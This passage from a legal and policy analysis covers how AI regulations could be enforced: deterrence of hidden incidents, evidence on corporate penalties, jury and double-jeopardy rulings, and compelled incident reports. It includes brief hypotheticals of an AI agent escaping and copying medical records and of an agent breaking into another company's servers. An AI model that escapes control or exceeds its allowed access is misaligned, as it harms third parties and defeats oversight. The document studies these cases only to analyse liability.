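| Late registration, New York | $20,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 | $81,000 |
| Late registration, FRONTIER Act | $20,000 | $90,000 | $450,000 | $810,000 |
| Larkfield hides an incident for 90 days, FRONTIER Act | $9.2 million | $9 million | $45 million | $81 million |
| Anthropic-sized developer does the same, FRONTIER Act | $1.03 billion | $9 million | $45 million | $81 million |
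| Larkfield hides an incident, EU | $9.2 million | $1.8 million | $9 million | $16.2 million |
| Anthropic-sized developer does the same, EU | $1.03 billion | $204 million | $1.02 billion | $1.84 billion |

The FRONTIER Act's penalty would deter Larkfield if the probability of punishment were above about 10%. The larger developer would profit even if punishment were certain, because it would have to stay silent for more than 1,000 days before the maximum penalty exceeded its gain. Under the EU's rule, the probability would have to be about 51% to deter either company. The threshold is the same for both because the gain and the fine both rise with revenue.

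### What studies of companies have found

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues combined results from experiments, surveys and statistical studies of whether legal measures reduce lawbreaking by companies and their managers. They calculated 25 average effects for different measures and types of study. Sixteen pointed towards less offending, but only four were statistically significant.

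The results for punitive sanctions were weak. Ten studies that compared companies at a single point in time gave an average correlation of 0.083 between punishment and less offending. This correlation could be due to chance, and it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in offending between companies. The category combines fines and prosecutions, so their effects can't be compared. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a summary from the US Justice Department, also reports no significant effect, but it relies on the same ten studies.

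This is not good evidence that penalties do nothing. Companies that break more rules also attract more penalties, which can hide a real deterrent effect when companies are compared at a single point in time. But Simpson and colleagues also found that older studies and those with weaker designs tended to show stronger deterrence, which suggests that better research might not strengthen the case for punishment.

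Their results for regulatory policy, which includes inspections and the agency's resources, were contradictory. In eight studies that compared groups of companies, regulation was associated with much less offending, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. In 18 correlational studies, it was associated with slightly more offending on average, but the effect was not significant. Combinations of measures did better, with small but significant average effects on both companies and individuals, though again only in studies that looked at one point in time.

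*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), by some of the same researchers, drew on 80 results from 58 studies and again found the most consistent effect for mixtures of measures. The researchers also thought that regular inspections could have a substantial effect if the agency combined them with cooperation or education. In a policy essay, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, John Braithwaite called their conclusions credible and stressed inspections in particular. Braithwaite is not a neutral judge, since he and Ian Ayres had recommended a mixture of persuasion and punishment in *Responsive Regulation*.

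A newer review, *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2024), reached similar conclusions. It examined 35 studies and found mixed results for sanctions and better ones for inspections. Knowledge of the rules, social pressure and a belief that compliance matters seemed to influence behaviour more than automatic reactions such as fear of punishment. The review did not search the literature systematically, and 22 of its studies covered only the United States. The Dutch financial regulator, which has an interest in finding that inspections succeed, funded 80% of the work.

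The best single study of whether inspections work comes from workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied Californian workplaces that the state had picked for inspection at random. Compared with similar uninspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were safer to begin with. But the inspectors could impose penalties for what they found, so the study measured the combined effect of inspections and possible penalties.

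### Repeat offending and punished managers

If large settlements deterred companies well, few would offend again. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then US Deputy Attorney General, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal cases involved companies with an earlier criminal settlement. This does not establish that settlements fail to deter, because the figure is a share of cases rather than the share of punished companies that reoffend. A bank with 100,000 employees also has more chances to break the law than a small firm, whatever its past penalties.

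Studies that follow companies over time should give a better answer. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 of them. Many companies offended occasionally, while others offended often or not at all. However, companies seldom face criminal sanctions, so there are few cases that show what a conviction does. The review noted that nobody knows how civil, administrative and criminal cases together affect later offending. It also warned that companies may break rules out of defiance if they see supervision as excessive or unfair.

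There is even less evidence on managers. Simpson and colleagues averaged 17 results from studies of individuals at one point in time and found that punitive sanctions had effects close to zero. These studies did not isolate the threat of prison for executives. *Specific Deterrence in a Sample of Offenders Convicted of White-Collar Crimes* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1995) compared offenders who went to prison with similar offenders who did not. Prison did not significantly change the chance of another arrest over the next ten and a half years.

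That study measured how prison affected people who had already served a sentence. It did not test whether the threat of prison deters executives who have never been charged, which is what supporters of criminal penalties mostly hope for. Such executives may well be easier to deter than former prisoners, because they still have careers and reputations to lose.

### A model of AI regulators who stop looking

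*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private organisations that regulate AI companies. In the model, a good regulator spends money on detection and catches unsafe companies at a fixed rate, while a bad one spends nothing and catches none. Companies see which kind they face before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Skipping safety work lets them develop AI faster but risks a disaster.

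Under the obvious scheme, a regulator earns a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Suppose good detection costs the regulator 1 unit and the bounty is 1.2. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator is good at detection, so that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1 unit. A poor regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and companies become unsafe again.

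Bova and colleagues proposed *vigilant incentives* instead. The government pays every regulator 1.2, but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The regulator with good detection now keeps 0.2 even when companies behave safely and there is nobody to catch. The regulator with poor detection earns nothing when companies exploit it, because it loses its payment.

In the model's main example, a detection rate of about 60% worked best. A lower rate calls for a harsher penalty, which here means slowing the company's development or barring it from the market. A much higher rate deters some companies from taking risks that would benefit society on balance. That drawback matters less if a disaster would mostly harm people outside the company.

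The 60% depends on the model's assumptions and is not a target for a real agency. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which learn by copying their more successful peers. It also assumes that the government can find out what a regulator missed. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would face a similar threat, since they could lose their licences for poor work. But that threat has little force if the government can't check them independently.

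An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports the general idea. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors rechecked their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. The FRONTIER Act would leave AI developers to choose and pay their own verifiers, as Gujarat's factories normally did with their auditors.

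### Equal deterrence at different social costs

If a company considers only the chance of being penalised multiplied by the size of the penalty, a government can get the same deterrence from frequent checks with small fines or rare checks with huge ones. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) uses a model to show why these combinations may not be equally good for society, because audits sometimes accuse honest people and a heavy penalty does them more harm.

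Suppose a cheat gains 1 unit, so the expected penalty must reach 1. Officials could catch half of all cheats and impose a penalty of 2, or catch one in eight and impose a penalty of 8. Assume that half the population is honest, that an honest person's chance of being falsely accused is a tenth of a cheat's chance of being caught, and that checking at full strength costs 0.05 per person. In the model, the harm to a wrongly accused person rises with the square of the penalty, and the total cost to society is 0.10 with the smaller penalty and 0.21 with the larger one. With the larger penalty, officials accuse only a quarter as many honest people, but each suffers 16 times the harm.

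An organisation that runs the checks but does not bear that harm will prefer heavy penalties and few checks, because checks cost it money. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found that checking more than needed to deter cheats makes matters worse, because the extra checks only catch honest people.

The concern about false accusations comes from a model of people who fake information to pass an automated decision, such as a borrower who inflates an income to get a loan. In the model, applicants know the chance of a check and the penalty. It does not cover AI regulation, but the concern still applies there. If officials wrongly conclude from cloud invoices that Larkfield's training run crossed the compute threshold, a $90,000 penalty would be a nuisance, but a prosecution could destroy the company before it had used the logs to clear itself.

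### Turnover, prison or inspections

Turnover-based fines adjust for company size, as their supporters say, but they do not make up for poor detection. In the example of the hidden incident, a company of any size that put its chance of punishment at 20% would profit from silence under the EU's 3% maximum. A 15% maximum would lower the chance of punishment needed to deter this to about 10%, but only if the Commission were willing to impose it. A percentage is also a weak threat to a start-up with huge investment and hardly any sales, for which the EU's fixed €15 million matters more.

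Personal liability is not the only thing that works, since the Californian inspections reduced injuries without relying on prison. Its deterrent effect also depends on the chance of conviction. If a chief executive would gain $10 million in shares by hiding an incident, and would give up $50 million to avoid the likely sentence, the threat works only if they think the chance of conviction is above 20%. Prosecutors charge senior executives so rarely that few executives would put it that high. The case for personal liability is stronger when the company is close to bankruptcy.

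The evidence is strongest for the claim that more inspection works better than higher penalties, but the advantage has limits. Better detection can raise the expected penalty up to tenfold if officials now punish 10% of breaches, but by at most a ninth if they already punish 90%. Even if officials punished every breach, New York's $90,000 penalty would not outweigh a $50 million gain from secrecy.

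Inspectors also have to visit the right places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the state's regulator inspected some factories more often, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and its own staff were better at finding those than random visits were. An AI regulator with a handful of large developers can visit all of them, so choosing which to inspect is less of a problem, but it would still have to find any developer that never registered.

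## Who may punish, and how compelled reports may be used

The inspectors who find a hidden incident may work for the same agency that decides whether the company is guilty and how much it owes. American and European courts limit that arrangement in different ways. They also limit how officials may use reports that people or companies are legally required to write, which matters for AI because much of the evidence will come from developers' own reports.

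### One agency as investigator and judge

Supporters of agency penalties argue that specialists decide technical cases more cheaply and consistently than juries. An AI office that had decided ten disputes over how to count training operations could decide the eleventh in weeks. Critics answer that officials who have spent a year building a case will be slow to admit it was wrong. Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court has cited figures showing that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) won about 90% of contested cases in its own tribunal, compared with 69% in federal court. That gap doesn't prove bias, since the SEC chose where to bring each case and may have brought the easier ones in its own tribunal.

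The US Constitution can allow one body to both investigate and judge a case. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a Wisconsin medical board investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on suspending his licence, because nobody had shown that its members were biased. The Court is stricter when the fines help fund the government whose official judges the case. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), it ruled against an Ohio village whose mayor tried traffic cases, because the fines made up a large part of the village's income. An AI office that kept the penalties it levied would be open to the same objection.

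### Two rulings on juries

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", which covers most claims for money of the kind that English common-law courts traditionally decided. In 2013 the SEC accused George Jarkesy, who ran two investment funds, of misleading investors, and chose to hear the case itself. In such cases the Commission presides while its enforcement division prosecutes, and it can admit hearsay that a federal court would exclude. On appeal, judges must accept the SEC's findings of fact if the record sufficiently supports them. The SEC ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000.

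In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury. The SEC was seeking civil penalties to punish and deter, a kind of remedy traditionally imposed by courts of law, and its accusation closely resembled common-law fraud. Congress can leave some disputes to agencies under an exception for "public rights", which covers areas such as taxes, immigration and public benefits. The SEC relied on *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court had allowed an agency to penalise employers for breaking workplace safety rules. The majority did not overrule that case, but distinguished it because the safety rules had created claims "unknown to the common law", whereas fraud is one of the oldest common-law claims.

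Two years later, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a weaker kind of order. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had found that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect their customers' location data, and it assessed penalties of about $57 million and $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury first. On 4 June, the Court ruled against them by eight votes to one because the FCC's orders had not obliged them to pay.

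A company that receives such an order can ignore it. The FCC cannot seize the company's assets, charge interest or use the unpaid order against it in other FCC proceedings. The Justice Department then has five years to sue. If it does, a jury decides the facts afresh, giving no weight to the FCC's findings. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties from a person's wages or tax refund.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the government needed a jury trial before it could force the companies to pay. He dissented because the FCC had written in its orders that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and he thought the companies deserved another chance now that they knew the orders were not binding. An AI agency could avoid that objection by stating in each order that the company need not pay until a court orders it to.

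### A federal AI agency with its own fines

Suppose Congress created an AI agency that could fine Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, and collect the money itself. If Larkfield had made up the list of owners in its registration, the case would closely resemble fraud, and *Jarkesy* would probably require a jury. A late registration is closer to *Atlas Roofing*, because the common law had no duty to register an AI model. The agency might therefore be able to punish lateness without a jury.

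Even an agency's own power to penalise missing forms would be uncertain. The appeals court in Jarkesy's case compared the SEC's claim to an old lawsuit for a debt, and that comparison could cover almost any money penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness, because it would let Homeland Security itself penalise a company for disobeying a shutdown order. Its sponsors would have to persuade judges that the claim had no common-law equivalent.

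Congress could instead copy the FCC's procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) advises that such a statute should provide for a fresh jury trial and, until then, should allow no interest, no penalty for non-payment and no use of the order against the company elsewhere. According to one brief in the case, at least 11 other federal statutes have similar procedures. The drawback is that delay makes an interest-free order cheaper for the company, which pays nothing if the Justice Department never sues.

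The agency's dependence on the Justice Department is a problem because prosecutors have their own priorities and may not want to argue about training operations. Congress could let the agency's own lawyers bring the suit. It could also let the company choose between an agency hearing and a federal court, and the Congressional Research Service sees some support for this approach in the AT&T ruling. A company that chose the agency hearing would give up its right to a jury. Most companies facing a small penalty would probably do so, because lawyers for a trial would cost more than the penalty.

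The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these difficulties because an attorney general would have to sue for every penalty. Either side could ask for a jury to decide whether Larkfield had broken the rule. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the judge can then set the amount of the penalty, unless the bill fixes it. A judge alone would decide whether to issue an injunction, since the jury right does not cover injunctions.

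The emergency orders are less certain. In a suit for disobeying a final order, the U.S. House of Representatives text would stop Larkfield from contesting the order's validity. A jury could decide whether Larkfield had kept its model running, but not whether the model had presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Larkfield could argue that this lets an official conclusively decide a fact on which the penalty depends, which *Jarkesy* forbids. The government would answer that it is punishing disobedience, and that juries have never decided in advance which activities are too dangerous to continue. The government's argument is probably stronger, particularly because Larkfield could challenge the order in a separate case.

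### New York's agency penalty

The Seventh Amendment does not apply to the states, so New York's office can levy its daily penalty without a jury, after the hearing that the New York State Senate text requires. The federal guarantee of due process does apply to the states, so the official who decides must not be biased or have a financial interest in the result.

Larkfield could ask a state court to overturn the penalty, but the judge would normally check only whether substantial evidence supported the office's findings. A company in New York therefore has less protection against a mistaken finding than one that receives an FCC order. That is easier to accept for Larkfield's $90,000 penalty than for one of $10 million, and New York does send its million-dollar penalties through a court. If a legislature raised the daily rate a hundredfold to deter the largest developers, it would have a good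 reason to move those cases to court too.

### Europe's answer

European countries mostly have no civil juries. Their judges ask instead whether a penalty is criminal in substance, because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial on any "criminal charge". *Engel v. the Netherlands* (1976) was a case about soldiers who had been disciplined. The European Court of Human Rights considered how national law classified the offence, what kind of offence it was and how severe the penalty could be, so a statute cannot remove the protection by calling a punishment administrative.

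*Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011) applied this test to a €6 million fine. Italy's competition authority had imposed it on the company for fixing the price of diabetes tests. The court treated the fine as criminal because the authority meant it to punish and deter, but found no breach of the Convention. An agency may impose such a fine if a court with *full jurisdiction* can then re-examine the facts and the law and change the decision. One judge dissented, arguing that the Italian courts had not been free to replace the authority's technical judgement with their own.

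The AI Act's fines on model providers are large and meant to deter, so they would almost certainly count as criminal under the Convention. The European Commission can still both investigate and decide cases, because the EU's Court of Justice can change the fine. The EU has not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives equivalent protection. The dissent in *Menarini* could matter if Larkfield and the AI Office disagree about whether a safety test was adequate, because on its reasoning a judge who simply accepts the office's view has not provided full review.

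A fined company also bears more of the burden in Europe than under the American FCC procedure, because it has to start the court case and its appeal does not automatically suspend the fine. In competition cases, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment while the appeal continues.

### Punishing the same conduct twice

An AI agent that escapes and copies customers' medical records could lead to one case under the AI Act and another under data protection law. The EU's Charter forbids trying or punishing a person twice for the same offence, and companies can rely on it too. The Court of Justice explained the limits of this rule in *bpost* (2022). Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority then fined it about €37.4 million over the same pricing system. A court later annulled the regulator's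 fine.

The judges held that two punitive cases over the same facts can be lawful if they pursue different aims and clear rules let the company predict both. The authorities must also coordinate, act close together in time and keep the combined penalty proportionate. For the escaped agent, the AI Office and the data protection authority would have to share evidence early, and whichever decided second would have to take the first fine into account. A second authority that waited four years and then started over would have trouble defending its case.

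American companies have less protection against being punished twice for the same conduct. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let prosecutors indict three bankers who had already paid civil penalties over the same loans, because it did not regard those penalties as criminal punishment. State and federal prosecutors can also charge the same conduct separately. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order could therefore face both the civil penalty and a prosecution.

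### Compulsory reports and the right to silence

The Fifth Amendment says that nobody can be compelled to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. American courts have held since 1906 that companies do not have this right, so the amendment does not prevent a law from requiring a company to report an incident, even though a truthful report may describe a crime. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), prosecutors demanded the records of two small companies that Randy Braswell owned and ran. He had to hand them over even though this might incriminate him personally, because he held them on the companies' behalf. Prosecutors could not, however, tell the jury that he was the person who had produced them.

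An individual who runs a business without a company has the right against self-incrimination, but it may not cover records that the law requires the business to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to produce sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep, and prosecutors could use them against him. Courts later limited this *required records* rule to essentially regulatory schemes, and to records that a business would normally keep and that have a public character.

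The Court reached the opposite result where registering itself amounted to a confession. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), it refused to make members of the Communist Party register, since admitting membership could help prosecutors convict them. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), a federal law required professional gamblers to register and pay a tax, although almost every state banned their business. The tax office passed the names to prosecutors. The Court left the duty in place but held that a gambler who claimed the right to silence could not be convicted for failing to register.

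AI registration is closer to *Shapiro*, because training a large model is lawful and a registration statement mostly contains names and addresses. But if Congress outlawed systems with dangerous traits and required everyone who possessed one to register it, a hobbyist with a banned model on a home computer could refuse, as Marchetti did. The same problem arose with illegal firearms in 1968, when the Court upheld a similar refusal by a man with a sawn-off shotgun. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration details against the owner for earlier or simultaneous offences, and the Court accepted the new law in 1971.

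EU law gives companies slightly more protection and similarly distinguishes them from individuals. Under *Orkem* (1989), the Commission can make a company supply facts and documents but cannot make it admit a breach. The AI Office could therefore ask Larkfield when an agent gained access to the internet, but not why Larkfield had broken the AI Act.

In *DB v. Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator, Consob, had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and €50,000 for refusing to answer its questions. The Court of Justice held that a regulator cannot penalise a person for refusing to give answers that could expose them to a criminal conviction or a punitive administrative fine. The person must still attend the interview and cannot use the right to silence merely to delay it.

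### An engineer's report

Suppose an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act bars Larkfield from connecting a model to the internet. One evening, an engineer who has read the order connects the model anyway, and an agent breaks into another company's servers. The next morning, managers tell everyone involved to write down what happened or lose their jobs. The engineer writes, "I turned on network access at 9:40 p.m. because the test was late." Larkfield attaches that statement to the report it must send to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

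Both Commerce and the state attorneys general who have opted in would see the report. If the incident threatened someone's life, Larkfield would also have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill directs Commerce to limit access to people who need to know, but it does not address the use of a report as evidence.

Federal prosecutors charge the engineer with wilfully violating the order, and offer the statement to prove that the engineer acted on purpose. The engineer's lawyer objects that the statement was compelled, but the objection would probably fail. The duty to report falls on Larkfield, which has no right to silence, and the threat of dismissal came from a private employer rather than the government.

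The exception is when officials direct the employer. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found that the government had in effect outsourced an investigation to Deutsche Bank, so a trader's interviews with the bank's lawyers counted as compelled. If Commerce officials had told Larkfield whom to question and what to ask, the engineer could make the same argument. The engineer could also refuse to talk to the FBI, although by then the written statement would already contain most of the incriminating information.

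European judges also look for pressure from the state and object strongly to it. British inspectors had the legal power to make Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors read his answers to the jury. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this made his trial unfair. If an official had ordered the engineer to answer on pain of a penalty, the same ruling would keep the answers out of a criminal trial, but not the server logs, which existed whether or not the engineer spoke.

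Larkfield did not need to send the statement. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, New York's reporting form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The federal bill has a similar list, and Commerce could add to it. A company can provide this information accurately without naming anyone. Once the engineer has a lawyer, investigators can ask who turned on the access.

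### Fair notice near a compute threshold

A person who did not know of a duty to register cannot always be punished for failing to do so. Los Angeles once required anyone with a serious criminal conviction to register with the police after five days in the city. Virginia Lambert, who had lived there for more than seven years, said she had never heard of the rule. A court fined her $250 and put her on probation. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction by five votes to four. Lambert had only stayed in the city, which would not have prompted anyone to look for a rule, so the state had to show that she knew of the duty or probably did.

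Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, predicted that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law", and courts have since applied it narrowly. A large developer could seldom rely on it, because training a frontier model is deliberate and expensive, and the dangers are well publicised. In 1971 the Court held that a company shipping dangerous acids could be presumed to know that regulations existed, and judges would probably presume the same of Larkfield.

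Most developers near the threshold will know the rule but be unsure how many operations a run used. They cannot rely on *Lambert*, because it concerns ignorance of a legal duty, not a wrong estimate.

A company that adapts someone else's model would have the strongest claim, because fine-tuning counts towards the FRONTIER Act's computing total. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so on one reading the company has become a frontier developer and must report incidents, although it did only 2% of the computing. If the original developer never published its figure, the small company could not have calculated the total.

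That company would face a civil penalty. *Lambert* does not directly apply to civil penalties, but regulators must still give fair notice before imposing them. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the FCC had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired. So if the Commerce Department did not publish its method of counting operations until June, it could have difficulty penalising a run that ended in May, provided the company's own method had been reasonable.

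Parts of the federal bill give good notice. The duty to register would begin a year after enactment at the earliest, and companies would check their revenue and spending on the first day of each month. The drafting is less careful in the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. A judge would probably conclude that the sponsors meant paragraph 12, but Congress should correct the reference before the penalty of $1 million a day takes effect.

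### Safeguards that a statute could include

An agency can have one team investigate and another decide. The US Administrative Procedure Act bars an official who prosecuted a case from helping to decide it, but the ban covers only certain formal hearings and does not apply to the agency's heads. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly stop someone who helped prepare a provisional order from serving as the hearing officer for that order, though adding a sentence to the Act could prevent this.

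American law on oil spills offers a model for incident reports. A person in charge of a ship or facility who fails to report a spill can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors cannot use the notification, or evidence they found by exploiting it, against the individual who made it, except to prove that the individual lied. Congress removed this protection from companies in 1990. An AI statute could copy this arrangement and extend the protection to employees whose accounts the company includes in its report. Larkfield would still owe its penalty, and prosecutors could still charge the engineer if they had learned about the network access from another source.

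This protection can make later prosecutions harder. Congress made Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, testify under a promise that nobody would use the testimony against him. He was later convicted, but in 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because witnesses at the trial might have been influenced by hearing his testimony. An AI regulator that circulated a protected report widely could spoil a prosecution in the same way. The regulator should record who reads each report and keep prosecutors away from the protected parts until they have gathered their own evidence.

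Employees also need to know who is questioning them and why. American company lawyers normally warn staff that their client is the company, which can pass on whatever an employee says. The SEC gives witnesses a form explaining that it may share their answers with prosecutors. An AI office could give a similar notice before every interview and state whether the person has to answer. The Miranda warning is not a substitute, because American officers have to give it only to suspects in custody.

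*United States v. Kordel* (1970) lets the government run civil and criminal investigations at the same time, but suggests that it may not bring a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. An AI statute could require officials to tell a person in writing once they have referred the case to prosecutors. It could also let a judge postpone that person's testimony in the civil case until the criminal case ends, while the company continues to hand over its logs and fix the fault.
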